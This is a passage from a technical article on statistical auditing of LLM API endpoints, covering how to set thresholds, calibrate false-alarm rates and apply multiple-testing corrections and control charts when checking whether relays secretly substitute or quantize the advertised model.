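A correlation of 0.1 is only an example, and differences in how often each question fails can have the opposite effect, reducing the variation between runs. The formula gives every question the same chance of failing, but in practice a few questions may fail often and most never. If the same three questions failed in every run and the other 221 never did, each run would have exactly three mismatches.

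An auditor can measure the combined effect by running the reference perhaps 20 times and dividing the variance of the mismatch counts by the binomial variance, n × p × (1 − p), where p is the average mismatch rate. For Sonnet, the binomial variance is about 3. An observed variance near 6 would confirm a design effect of about 2, and an observed variance of 1 would mean the standard cut-off is already cautious.

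Another solution is to treat each request as a single observation. Fang and colleagues do this in a version of KBF for relays that divert only some requests. They send each group of questions to the audited endpoint twice and compare both mismatch rates with the reference's rate on the same group. Each round scores +1 if the audited endpoint did worse than the reference, −1 if it did better and 0 for a tie.

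Suppose the reference made no errors on one group, while the endpoint made two in the first round and none in the second. The group scores 1 + 0 = 1. If both endpoints serve the same model, each of the three records was equally likely to be the reference's. The score would have been −2 if the reference's record were the one with two errors, and 1 if it were the other clean record. The test reassigns the reference label in this way across all groups to find how often chance alone would produce a total at least as high as the real one. The test allows errors within a group to be correlated to any degree.

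This protection reduces the test's power because the test discards the size of each difference. In simulations with stored answers, the relay had to divert 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class, for the test to reach 95% power. With one round instead of two, a relay that advertised Sonnet 4.6 and substituted GLM-5 had to divert 75% of requests for the test to reach that power.

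Neither correction helps if the error rate changes between the calibration and the audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* shows this with a rule much like KBF's. The first version of the IRIS test used a normal approximation to compare the audited endpoint's share of tells (answers the reference would rarely give) with the share in a fresh batch of reference answers. Across 218 pairs of advertised and substitute models, the false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% but reached 56% for one pair. The problem arose in 22 pairs whose reference batch contained no tells, because the test then estimated an honest endpoint's rate of tells as zero.

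Replacing this with an exact binomial test against a 90% Clopper–Pearson bound cut the average false-alarm rate to 0.65%, but power at a substitution rate of 30% fell from 85% to 78%. One pair still had a false-alarm rate of 39%. Its reference batch had no tells, which gave a bound of 2.3%, but the honest answers in the audit had a true rate of 6.2%. That bound implies a batch of about 100 answers. At a rate of 6.2%, a batch of that size would contain no tells less than 0.2% of the time, so the two batches of honest answers probably differed in some way. An auditor who collects calibration answers at several different times may see such differences before setting the threshold.

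### Answers the auditor can't read

KBF leaves unreadable answers out of the count, which is fair if they occur at random. But a model is more likely to refuse or hedge on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, and those are the questions that would reveal a substitute.

Suppose a substitute would get 30 of the 224 Sonnet questions wrong, well above the cut-off of 16. If it declines to answer 20 of those 30, the auditor counts 10 mismatches in 204 valid answers. The cut-off for 204 answers is 15, so the substitute passes.

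Counting every unreadable answer as a mismatch, as Fang and colleagues did in some of their component tests, can instead make an honest endpoint fail. If an honest endpoint has 3 real mismatches and its wrapper turns 15 other answers into unreadable sentences, it would score 18 mismatches and fail.

Keeping unreadable answers in their own category is safer. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a study that tried to recognize related models from the token counts that APIs report, sorts results into informative, uninformative and error. It also fixes in advance how much usable data a comparison needs. Its final test used new pairs of endpoints and lost half of them to rate limits, data policies and missing usage reports. An audit can similarly compare the shares of unreadable answers from the two endpoints and give no verdict if the shares differ widely. If counting unreadable answers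 as mismatches changes the verdict, the auditor should report that.

A threshold that looks perfect during development can perform much worse in testing. In the same study, a fixed threshold classified every development pair correctly, but in the final test it detected only half of the related pairs that had enough data.

### How many honest trials support a false-alarm rate

The calculated false-alarm rate depends on assumptions, so auditors also check the rule on endpoints they know to be honest. KBF raised no false alarms in 16 such trials. If its true false-alarm rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − f)¹⁶. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

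(1 − f)ᴺ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 16, f is 17.1%, so 16 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a rule that falsely flags about one honest provider in six. The same formula gives the 9.5% limit for the 30 trials with role prompts. The quick approximation 3/N gives 19% and 10%.

In September 2026, Fang and colleagues added 28 honest trials with new probe sets, again without a false alarm. Combining these with the first 16 trials lowers the upper limit on the false alarm rate to 6.6%, although 15 of the 28 models had also been in the first group. The 80 trials with varied prompts produced two false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 7.7%. These limits apply to the average rate across models, and a noisy model such as GLM-4.7-Flash can have a much higher rate.

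The next table gives the number of independent honest trials an auditor needs, at 95% confidence, to support a stated false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate to support | With no false alarms | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The auditor should choose the number of trials before starting. An auditor who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will set the threshold too low.

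Direct testing cannot practically measure very small false-alarm rates. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes an audit based on verifiable computation, reports that its thresholds classified thousands of honest requests correctly and that this makes direct estimation of the false-alarm rate infeasible. It still puts the rate below one in 100,000 per request. Supporting that figure by counting alone would take about 300,000 honest requests with no false alarms, so the estimate must rest on further assumptions about how rare extreme values are.

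*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests whether one model derives from another by looking for planted responses. It found no false positives in 100 calibration trials, so it uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the false positive rate, which is 3% at 95% confidence, instead of zero. It computes the bound separately for three base models and keeps the highest.

A rule that flags an endpoint after a single suspicious answer needs much more calibration. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% over m requests, the probability that an honest answer looks suspicious must be at most 0.05/m. If none of N calibration answers looks suspicious, the upper bound on that probability is about 3/N, so m can be at most N/60. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives matching figures of 16 requests for 1,000 reference answers, 50 for 3,000, and 166 for 10,000. These are best cases, because real references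 occasionally produce a suspicious answer.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the two endpoints, needs no separate threshold. Gao and colleagues describe an alternative in which the auditor repeatedly draws two samples from the reference alone and records how far apart they are. This can be more powerful, but it needs many more reference answers. In their main tests, they used 15,000 stored answers per prompt for the full-precision models. At a nominal level of 5%, the measured false-alarm rates for eight models were between 4% and 7%.

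A permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two endpoints behave identically, while KBF's is that the audited endpoint's mismatch rate is no higher than the highest plausible rate for the reference. On the Sonnet counts, where the reference has 3 mismatches, a permutation test would flag an endpoint at 10 mismatches (p = 4.4%), whereas KBF requires 16. The permutation test would therefore flag the relay with a 5.4% mismatch rate, about 12 mismatches, but KBF would not.

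Because both endpoints answer the same questions, an auditor can detect even smaller changes with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where exactly one endpoint matched. If the reference alone matched on 15 of these and the audited endpoint alone matched on 3, the p-value is the chance of 15 or more heads in 18 fair coin flips, about 0.4%.

Fang and colleagues applied both approaches to nine providers of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, most of them serving quantized versions. KBF's rule flagged none. McNemar's test separated four from the reference, including one serving 4-bit GLM-4.7 weights (p = 0.00006). Those four results are false alarms if the auditor accepts quantization; otherwise, they are detections that KBF's rule missed.

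### Thresholds from simulated honest audits

An auditor can also set the threshold by simulating honest audits instead of using a formula. *API-TAIL* generates answers from a local copy of the advertised model and uses them to build 2,000 simulated audits for each configuration. It counts the atypical answers in each audit and takes the 95th percentile of those counts. The final thresholds, which cover several configurations at once, were between 5 and 8 atypical answers in 200. On 26 real honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, slightly above the intended 5%.

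This approach doesn't assume that every question has the same error rate. But simulations that draw stored answers one at a time separate any errors that occurred together, so they may underestimate how much real audits vary. Also, 4,000 simulated audits of one endpoint all reuse the same collection of answers, so the 26 endpoints are a better measure of how widely the threshold has worked.

The threshold also depends on when the compared answers were collected. To set the threshold for his single-word answers, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves by alternate repetitions and compared them. Both halves cover the same period, so any drift over hours or days affects them equally. In a real audit, the reference answers may be weeks older than the new ones, so answers from an honest endpoint could differ more from the reference than the two halves did in these trials.

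When a probe is cheap, the simplest way to set a threshold is to repeat the whole audit on the reference. If the auditor runs it 19 times on different days and flags the endpoint only when it has more mismatches than every one of those runs, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This is because the run on an endpoint that serves the reference model is one of 20 comparable runs, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of having more mismatches than all the others. With 99 reference runs, the limit is 1%. These limits hold however mismatches cluster within a run, and the auditor needs no binomial formula. At $0.24 each, 19 runs on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost less than $5.

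*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) applies the same logic to single replies in a long conversation. Its method, LINEUP, compares each reply from the audited endpoint with several replies that the official endpoint gives to the same conversation within the same minute. With four official replies, if the audited endpoint runs the official model, its reply should be the oddest of the five one time in five. The probability that it would be the oddest in six or more of ten independent turns is 0.6%. The method needs no stored threshold, and drift has no time to build up, but each audited reply requires four official ones. Both this method and the 19 runs assume that the two endpoints use the same settings.

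## Setting a threshold that covers many honest configurations

A threshold set from one reference configuration doesn't account for the others an honest provider might use, and a large enough audit will detect even a trivial difference between configurations. For example, in *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and told it to answer only yes or no. Adding periods to the initials raised the share of "Yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8%.

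Few users would care about the dots, but the two probabilities do differ. About 210 answers to each version are enough to detect the gap four times out of five at the 5% level. With the 168,700 answers per version that Acharyya and colleagues collected, the p-value is practically zero. More data can't solve the problem, because the test only detects whether the two distributions differ, and the user wanted to know whether the difference matters.

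### The nearest accepted answer

A composite null is a null hypothesis that holds if any one of several accepted possibilities explains the data. In the Fisher example, the possibilities are all the wordings the user considers equivalent, and in an API audit they are the deployment configurations the auditor considers honest. The test should reject the null only when the answers fit none of these possibilities.

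Acharyya and colleagues measure the distance to the closest accepted wording:

distance = minⱼ |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

Here p̂ⱼ is the share of "Yes" answers for accepted wording j, and p̂′ is the share for the wording being tested. The test rejects if the distance from p̂′ to the nearest p̂ⱼ is greater than a threshold ε. Suppose three accepted wordings give 87%, 92% and 95%, and ε is 3 points. A new wording that gives 94% passes because it is 1 point from 95%. One that gives 80% fails because it is 7 points from 87%.

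Nobody can try every equivalent wording, so ε has to allow for gaps between the ones tried. Acharyya and colleagues assume that the accepted probabilities are spread evenly between a lowest value a and a highest value b. If the tester tries m wordings and knows their probabilities exactly, the chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable wording is at most

(1 − ε / (b − a))ᵐ

With a range of 20 points, bringing this chance below 5% takes 11 wordings if ε is 5 points and 59 if ε is 1 point.

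Trying more wordings can also hide a real difference. The tester estimates each probability from a limited number of answers, so an estimate may land close to a truly different question by chance. If each estimate has an independent 1% chance of doing so, 10 wordings hide a real difference 10% of the time, and 50 wordings hide it 39% of the time. For a fixed budget, more wordings also mean fewer answers for each. The procedure therefore uses a small part of its budget to estimate a and b, then chooses the number of wordings, the answers per wording and ε together to get the most power at the desired false-alarm rate.

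In the experiment, the accepted set included variations such as "Professor", "Ronald" and "biostatistician". With this set, the test rarely rejected the version with dots. It readily detected the change when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician", but needed a larger budget to detect "geneticist", which is closer to the accepted wordings.

The smallest budget that guaranteed a 10% false-alarm rate was 2 million answers. The whole experiment sent about 20 million prompts to a model on a rented GPU and cost about $200. The guarantee also depends on the even spread, which the measured probabilities didn't follow. The method is therefore impractical for a commercial API, but it shows that each configuration an auditor accepts protects some honest providers and makes a real change harder to detect.

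### Testing against a list

Most audits use a shorter list of configurations and test the endpoint against each one separately. They flag the endpoint only if every test rejects, which amounts to using the largest p-value. The false-alarm rate stays at the level of a single test, however long the list is, because an honest endpoint uses one of the listed configurations. The test against that configuration wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only prevent a flag.

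When all the tests use the same mismatch count, the rule means taking the highest cut-off. In the invented grid from the wrapper tests, the quietest configuration gave a cut-off of 10 mismatches in 100, which flagged 7 of the 15 runs with a shop-assistant prompt. The noisiest configuration, the shop assistant at temperature 1.0, had 65 mismatches in 500 answers. The same cautious rule gives it a highest plausible mismatch rate of 16.9% and a cut-off of 24. None of the 30 honest runs reaches 24, but a substitute that mismatches on 20% of the questions is flagged in only 19% of audits, compared with over 99% at a cut-off of 10.

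Gao and colleagues applied the rule to two configurations, the full-precision weights and the 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Their test can barely distinguish the two, so accepting both probably reduced its power only slightly. However, these configurations account only for differences in precision. They requested temperature 1 from every endpoint, and an endpoint that used a different temperature could fail even with the right weights. The Perplexity endpoints failed every test and seemed to give less varied answers than the reference, which a lower temperature would also cause.

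An auditor can also define the accepted set by a limit instead of a list. *Learning to Test* (2026), a study of how to detect dynamic instability, accepts every deployment that violates a requirement no more often than a stated limit. It simulates deployments across a grid of violation rates up to that limit and keeps the largest resulting threshold. An API auditor could similarly accept any configuration that lowers accuracy on a coding benchmark by no more than one percentage point. The verdict would then depend on what the user loses, but the auditor would have to measure that loss directly, because text differences may not predict it well. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding benchmark, differences in text explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

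### Strict and tolerant auditors

Chauvin and colleagues take the strictest position, calling on providers to disclose every systematic shift. Their best argument is that users experience the whole service. A system prompt can give users a very different product without any change to the weights. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who accepts every system prompt would dismiss such incidents as benign.

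Under the strict view, the auditor doesn't have to guess at motives or list acceptable settings, but learns very little from a detected change about what happened. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. In one, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

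Fang and colleagues use a more tolerant standard, under which an endpoint is consistent with the reference if its behavior stays within the reference's normal variation, including reasonable effects of wrappers, temperature and serving software. This suits a customer who wants to know whether a relay provides Claude Sonnet. Such a customer expects a help-desk product to have its own instructions and doesn't care which GPU kernels are used. If an auditor plans to name providers publicly, the tolerance also protects honest providers that use unusual settings.

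Fang and colleagues say that a relay no longer serves the same endpoint if it secretly adds retrieval or tools to what it sells as a bare model. Yet two of the six configurations in their wrapper tests included retrieved documents, and they counted those endpoints as honest. These positions are consistent only if an endpoint's honesty depends on how the provider describes the product. Retrieval is then acceptable in a document assistant but a deviation in an API sold as direct access to a model.

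*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* treats a change as suspicious only if the gateway could profit from it. Its audit therefore ignores temperature, other decoding settings and reasoning effort, since changing them earns a gateway nothing extra under per-token billing. But this depends on the billing, because a provider that charges a flat monthly fee saves money by making the model reason less. Quantization is suspicious under either kind of billing because it cuts the provider's costs.

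When a provider publishes its settings, the auditor can test that one configuration and avoid losing statistical power by allowing for many. Otherwise, the auditor has to guess which settings an honest provider might use. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) tests whether an endpoint behaves like the reference under one stated configuration. It sends the same text to both, uses the declared sampling settings, and fixes the probes, answer categories and number of repetitions before collecting anything from the endpoint.

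### Quantization as the hard case

Whether an undisclosed quantized version counts as the advertised model depends partly on what the provider promised, and statistics can't settle that.

Whether a backend is flagged also depends on the test. Fang and colleagues checked nine mostly quantized backends. KBF flagged none of them, but McNemar's paired test found a difference in four, three serving GLM-4.7 and one serving DeepSeek-V3.2. Two of those four results would remain significant after correcting for nine tests.

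Advertised precision didn't reliably predict the test results. Two of the four separated providers declared 4-bit weights and the other two declared 8-bit. One of the 8-bit providers, Novita, had a p-value of 0.005, which was lower than one 4-bit provider's. The cause could be a different quantization method, a serving default or something else. An auditor who uses one local 8-bit copy to decide what 8-bit variation to accept may therefore still flag an honest 8-bit endpoint.

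A sensible rule is to hold providers to what they said. If a provider promises 16-bit weights, the auditor should leave 8-bit versions out of the null. If the provider discloses 8-bit weights, the 8-bit version is the right reference. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, two providers disclosed optimizations that affect the output. One of them, Together.ai, disclosed quantization and passed every test. (Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded the company, which the paper discloses.) If the provider says nothing, the auditor can report separately whether the endpoint matches the full-precision model and whether it matches a quantized one.

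### How API-TAIL absorbs honest variation

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, accepts a wide range of configurations and tries to recover some of the power lost by doing so. It is based on the observation that a changed setting usually shifts all the answers together, whereas a relay that diverts a few requests makes a few answers look very odd and doesn't affect the rest. The method adjusts for the common shift and then counts the odd answers.

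The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as Claude or GPT. The auditor sends the API 200 ordinary prompts, including real user conversations, code and mathematics, and collects one answer to each. A local copy of the model then computes how likely each token in the answers was, given the text before it.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. A long or creative answer naturally has more total surprisal than a short factual one. To make answers comparable, the method subtracts the surprisal the model would expect at each position and divides by the typical size of random fluctuations:

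z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

At token position t, sₜ is the surprisal of the token in the answer, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal when the model samples a token there at temperature T. If the endpoint serves the advertised model at temperature T, z should be roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about one answer in 740 would have z above 3.

For example, the three continuations of "The capital of Australia is" (Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne) have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, so their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. The expected surprisal is 0.83 and the variance is 0.42. If the right model wrote an answer with 30 choices like this one, the answer's total surprisal is typically within about 3.6 of the expected total.

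Suppose a substitute chooses the three options 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. This adds 0.48 of surprisal per choice, or 14.3 in total, which gives an average z of 4.0. Longer answers make the same difference easier to detect. With only ten choices, the average z would be 2.3, below the cut-off of 3.

### Fitting one temperature

A higher temperature also makes answers more surprising. If an honest provider ran the same model at a temperature of 1.3 instead of 1, the 30-choice answers would have an average z of 0.9. In a batch of 200, the expected number of answers with z above 3 would rise from 0.3 to about 5.

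To remove this shift, *API-TAIL* tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero:

T̂ = the value of T that minimizes |Σᵣ zᵣ(T)|

Here r runs over the answers. For the honest provider in the example, the fitted temperature would be close to 1.3, and the excess of high scores would disappear.

A partial substitution moves the fitted temperature much less. If 20 of the 200 answers come from a substitute and average 4.0, they add 80 to the total, which raises the batch average by only 0.4. The fit removes only that shift, so the substituted answers still average about 3.6 afterward. In the tests on short answers, replacing 10% of the answers raised the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567.

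The usual way to fit a temperature is maximum likelihood, which picks the temperature that makes the observed text most probable. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to answers with a lot of expected variation, whereas *API-TAIL* weights every answer equally because its next step counts answers. The two methods produced almost the same temperatures, but maximum likelihood left more high scores under honest settings such as repetition penalties. On long Qwen answers, using maximum likelihood meant raising the threshold from 5 to 10 atypical answers, and the power to detect a 10% substitution fell from 69% to 6%.

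### The largest threshold on the list

Penalties and system prompts also change the output in ways that no single temperature can imitate. The method handles what remains with a composite null. Simulated honest audits give a 95th percentile for each of the 16 to 19 configurations, and the largest of these becomes the threshold τ:

τ = max over configurations of the 95th percentile of K

where K is the number of answers with z above 3. The audit flags the endpoint if K is greater than τ.

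Suppose the 95th percentile of the number of high scores is 1 with default settings, 2 with a higher temperature, 4 with a system prompt and 7 with a repetition penalty. The threshold is the largest of these, 7. An endpoint with the repetition penalty then raises a false alarm in at most 5% of audits, and an endpoint with default settings almost never does. The real thresholds are between 5 and 8, roughly 20 to 30 times the 0.3 high scores expected from 200 answers when the settings match exactly.

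The developers tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, under two sampling setups. One used a fixed temperature of 0.5 and limited answers to 30 tokens. The other used each provider's default sampling and allowed up to 400 tokens. After excluding ten endpoints with known unusual settings, the highest false-alarm rates on the 26 ordinary endpoints were:

| Advertised model | Short answers | Long answers |
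|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 17 endpoints | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, 9 endpoints | 0.3% | 6.9% |

The developers had set a limit of 10% for every ordinary endpoint, and all 26 stayed below it, though their rates varied widely. On short Qwen answers, 15 of the 17 endpoints had a rate of 0.4% or less, while the model developer's own endpoint had the highest, 3.5%. The threshold has to accommodate the most unusual provider, so it is loose for most of the others.

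The list is also easy to get wrong. Leaving out the five penalty settings caused the 27% false-alarm rate for short answers on the model developer's own endpoint. The same omission raised the highest rate for long Qwen answers from 0.2% to 7.4% but didn't change the rates for Gemma. An auditor who hadn't profiled that endpoint could have calibrated carefully on the other 13 configurations and still falsely accused the model's developer.

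### What the method detects

The next table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected a relay that diverted 10% of them.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an independent provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
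| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Models from another family are easy to detect, and smaller relatives of the advertised model are only slightly harder. The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, is the hardest to detect. For the copy from the independent provider, doubling the audit from 200 to 400 requests raised the power from 33% to 62% on short answers and from 69% to 93% on long ones. At 200 requests, halving the substitution rate to 5% cut the power to 9% on short answers and 19% on long ones. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes of GPU time, so the larger audit is affordable.

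These simulations mixed real answers from the substitute with answers that the auditor's own copy generated under default settings. A real relay might also apply a penalty or a system prompt to the genuine model, which could raise or lower the test's power.

### What tolerance costs

In the long-answer tests, the method detected the copy of Qwen3.6-27B on its developer's platform in at most 7% of audits, even when the auditor sent 400 requests and the relay diverted 25% of them. The independent provider's copy was easy to detect under the same conditions. Both copies are the same release, so the difference probably comes from how each provider serves it. The long-answer tests used the providers' default sampling. If the developer's platform cuts off unlikely tokens, for example, its answers would contain fewer of the surprises that the method counts. The two copies had similar detection rates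 in the short-answer tests, which used fixed sampling.

More requests can't help if a substitution produces fewer atypical answers than an accepted configuration. Suppose one honest configuration on the list gives atypical answers 1.3% of the time. The 95th percentile of its atypical answer count in 200 requests is 5, which becomes the threshold. If a relay diverts 10% of requests to a substitute that gives atypical answers 5% of the time, the combined rate is about 0.6%. In an audit of 10,000 requests, the threshold would be around 150, but the relay would produce about 60 atypical answers. A larger audit is therefore more likely to miss the substitution.

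The same effect explains why the recalibrated text-similarity and rank-based tests had no power at a 10% substitution rate. To tolerate every setting on the list, their thresholds had to rise above anything a small substitution could produce. The thresholds became so loose that false-alarm rates on real endpoints were at most 0.5%. Removing the temperature fit from *API-TAIL*'s method while keeping the list also reduced its power to zero in three of the four settings. A test can therefore accept a longer list without losing power only if its measurement reacts much less to the accepted settings than to a different model. Fitting a temperature is one way to achieve this, and KBF achieves it by discarding questions whose answers change with the settings.

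An auditor who knows the provider's settings can still use the other tests by calibrating them on a single configuration. Calibrated this way, Gao and colleagues' test detects quantization and watermarks. The zeros in the comparison apply to an auditor who has to allow for every configuration on the list.

### The endpoint that announced its system prompt

*API-TAIL* also tests the ten endpoints that had been set aside. The provider of one, which serves Qwen3.8-27B, documents that it adds its own system prompt. The method flagged this endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list of honest configurations included only one system prompt, a default one, and this provider's prompt evidently had a different effect.

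Whether these flags are false alarms depends on what the auditor claims. The null hypothesis is that the advertised model produced the answers under one of the listed configurations. This endpoint's configuration probably isn't on the list, so rejecting the null hypothesis was correct. But if the auditor reports that the provider is serving a different model, the flag is a false alarm, assuming the endpoint runs Qwen3.8-27B as advertised. The provider also disclosed the prompt, so even a strict auditor would have little to object to.

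An auditor who tests unfamiliar endpoints should count such flags as false alarms, because they can't know in advance which endpoints are ordinary. Six of the ten special endpoints had a rate above the 10% limit in at least one of the two tests. On long Gemma answers, the five endpoints with 4-bit weights had rates from 2% to 53%, although the list included a 4-bit version of the model. Four of the five also ignored the requested temperature, and one of those four added a system prompt, so the numbers don't show which setting was responsible. If all 36 endpoints serve the advertised model, which nobody outside the companies running them has confirmed, the average false-alarm rate is 2.6% on short answers and 7.2% on long ones.

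Adding more system prompts to the list would protect more providers, but it could also raise the threshold for everyone. When a provider publishes its prompt, it is better for the auditor to give that prompt to the local copy, both when generating the honest answers and when scoring the endpoint's answers. This leaves the threshold for other providers unchanged. If the endpoint then passes, the prompt explains the flag.

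When a provider may not disclose every setting, an auditor can run the test against two lists of settings fixed in advance. The narrow list contains only the settings the provider documents, and the wide list adds any others the auditor is willing to accept. An endpoint that fails the narrow test but passes the wide one behaves differently from its documentation, but an ordinary setting could explain the difference. If it fails both, none of the accepted settings explains its answers. The auditor can run both tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, as long as the wide test counts only when the endpoint has failed the narrow one. An endpoint that matches its documentation then has at most a 5% chance of any false finding, and one that matches only the wide list has at most a 5% chance of failing the wide test.

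## Repeating the audit over time and across endpoints

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. An auditor who runs one independent test at that level on each of 28 honest endpoints has a 76% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.95²⁸). Testing one honest endpoint every day for a year produces about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05).

The figure of 18 is an average, and false alarms may come in clusters. If every daily audit uses the same calibration run, and that run happened to contain too few mismatches, the threshold is too low every day. One auditor might then see no false alarms all year, while another sees a hundred.

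Fang and colleagues used KBF, their boundary-fact method, to test 28 relay endpoints across six platforms and flagged seven at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, 28 honest endpoints would produce seven or more flags in about one in 2,700 such surveys, so chance can't plausibly explain all seven, though it could explain one or two.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/28 = 0.0018 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole survey at or below 5%. This holds even if the tests are related.

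Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer endpoints. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/28, then flags the endpoints with the i smallest p-values. It is more lenient, and its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

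The table applies all three to the seven flags. The p-values come from KBF's threshold rule, assuming that every answer was readable.

| Flagged endpoint | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five endpoints with mismatch rates of 13.4% to 47.9% | Below 0.000001 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Platform 11, 9.0% | 0.006 | Pass (limit 0.0018) | Pass (limit 0.0022) | Flag (limit 0.0107) |
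| Claude Opus 4.6 on Platform 2, 8.2% | 0.037 | Pass | Pass | Pass (limit 0.0125) |

Fang and colleagues mark the last two as close to the threshold. An auditor who plans to name companies should use Holm's method, since even one false accusation does harm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a few false flags only lead to some extra checking.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces each test's power to detect a real change. The next table uses the 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the threshold for a single test is 16 mismatches. The relay sends some requests to a substitute model that mismatches on half the questions.

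| Tests covered by the Bonferroni correction | Cut-off | Power at 10% diverted | Power at 20% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32% | 98% |
| 28 | 21 | 4% | 82% |
| 365 | 24 | Under 1% | 60% |

A relay that substitutes every request would still fail at any of these cut-offs.

### Confirming a flag with fresh answers

The auditor can repeat the test on flagged endpoints instead of tightening it. An honest endpoint that fails 5% of independent tests fails two in a row 0.25% of the time, so the chance of at least one double failure among 28 honest endpoints is about 7%. Daily audits of one honest endpoint would produce about one double failure a year, compared with 18 single failures. Repeating the test adds few queries because few honest endpoints need a second run.

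A stricter version uses the first run only to choose candidates. If it flags seven endpoints, the auditor collects new answers from those seven and applies a Bonferroni correction for seven tests instead of 28. The limit for each test is then 0.05/7, or about 0.7%, which corresponds to 19 mismatches on the Sonnet questions. A relay that diverts 20% of requests fails both runs about 90% of the time, compared with 82% under the full correction.

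The auditor must analyze the new answers separately, because adding them to the first batch would carry over any bad luck that caused the first flag. A second run also can't remove a lasting cause such as a hidden system prompt or an outdated reference, so the auditor should query the reference again too. Fang and colleagues ran three rounds on the Claude endpoints with high mismatch rates on two platforms, and one round on everything else. The two borderline Opus results, which most needed a repeat, therefore each come from a single run.

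### Control charts

Testing each daily audit separately ignores the pattern across days. Five slightly bad days in a row may be better evidence of a real model change than one very bad day.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as change-point detection, in which the monitor raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a limit. The limit is a trade-off between false alarms and delay. The classic example is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

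Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is today's mismatch count, and k is an allowance set between the normal count and the count the auditor wants to detect. The sum grows when xₜ is above k and shrinks when it is below, but never goes below zero. The auditor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h.

Suppose a daily audit uses 100 questions, an honest endpoint averages 3 mismatches a day, and the auditor sets both k and h to 5. After a model change, the daily counts are 7, 5, 6 and 8. The sum becomes 2, 2, 3 and then 6, so it passes h and triggers the alarm on the fourth day.

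If the errors are independent, this chart raises a false alarm about every 520 days and detects a rise to 6 mismatches a day in about 5 days. A simpler rule that flags any day with 9 or more mismatches raises a false alarm about every 310 days and takes about 7 days to detect the same rise.

Unlike a single test, a CUSUM chart on an honest endpoint will eventually raise a false alarm, so auditors report the average time between false alarms. The chart depends heavily on the estimate of self-noise. If the endpoint's normal rate is really 5%, the same settings raise a false alarm about every 11 days. An auditor should therefore collect several weeks of reference results before choosing k and h.

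### Tests that stay valid at every look

Auditors like to check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence looks strong, but with an ordinary test this raises the false-alarm rate. An auditor who applies a two-sided 5% test to a growing data set ten times, at equal intervals, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

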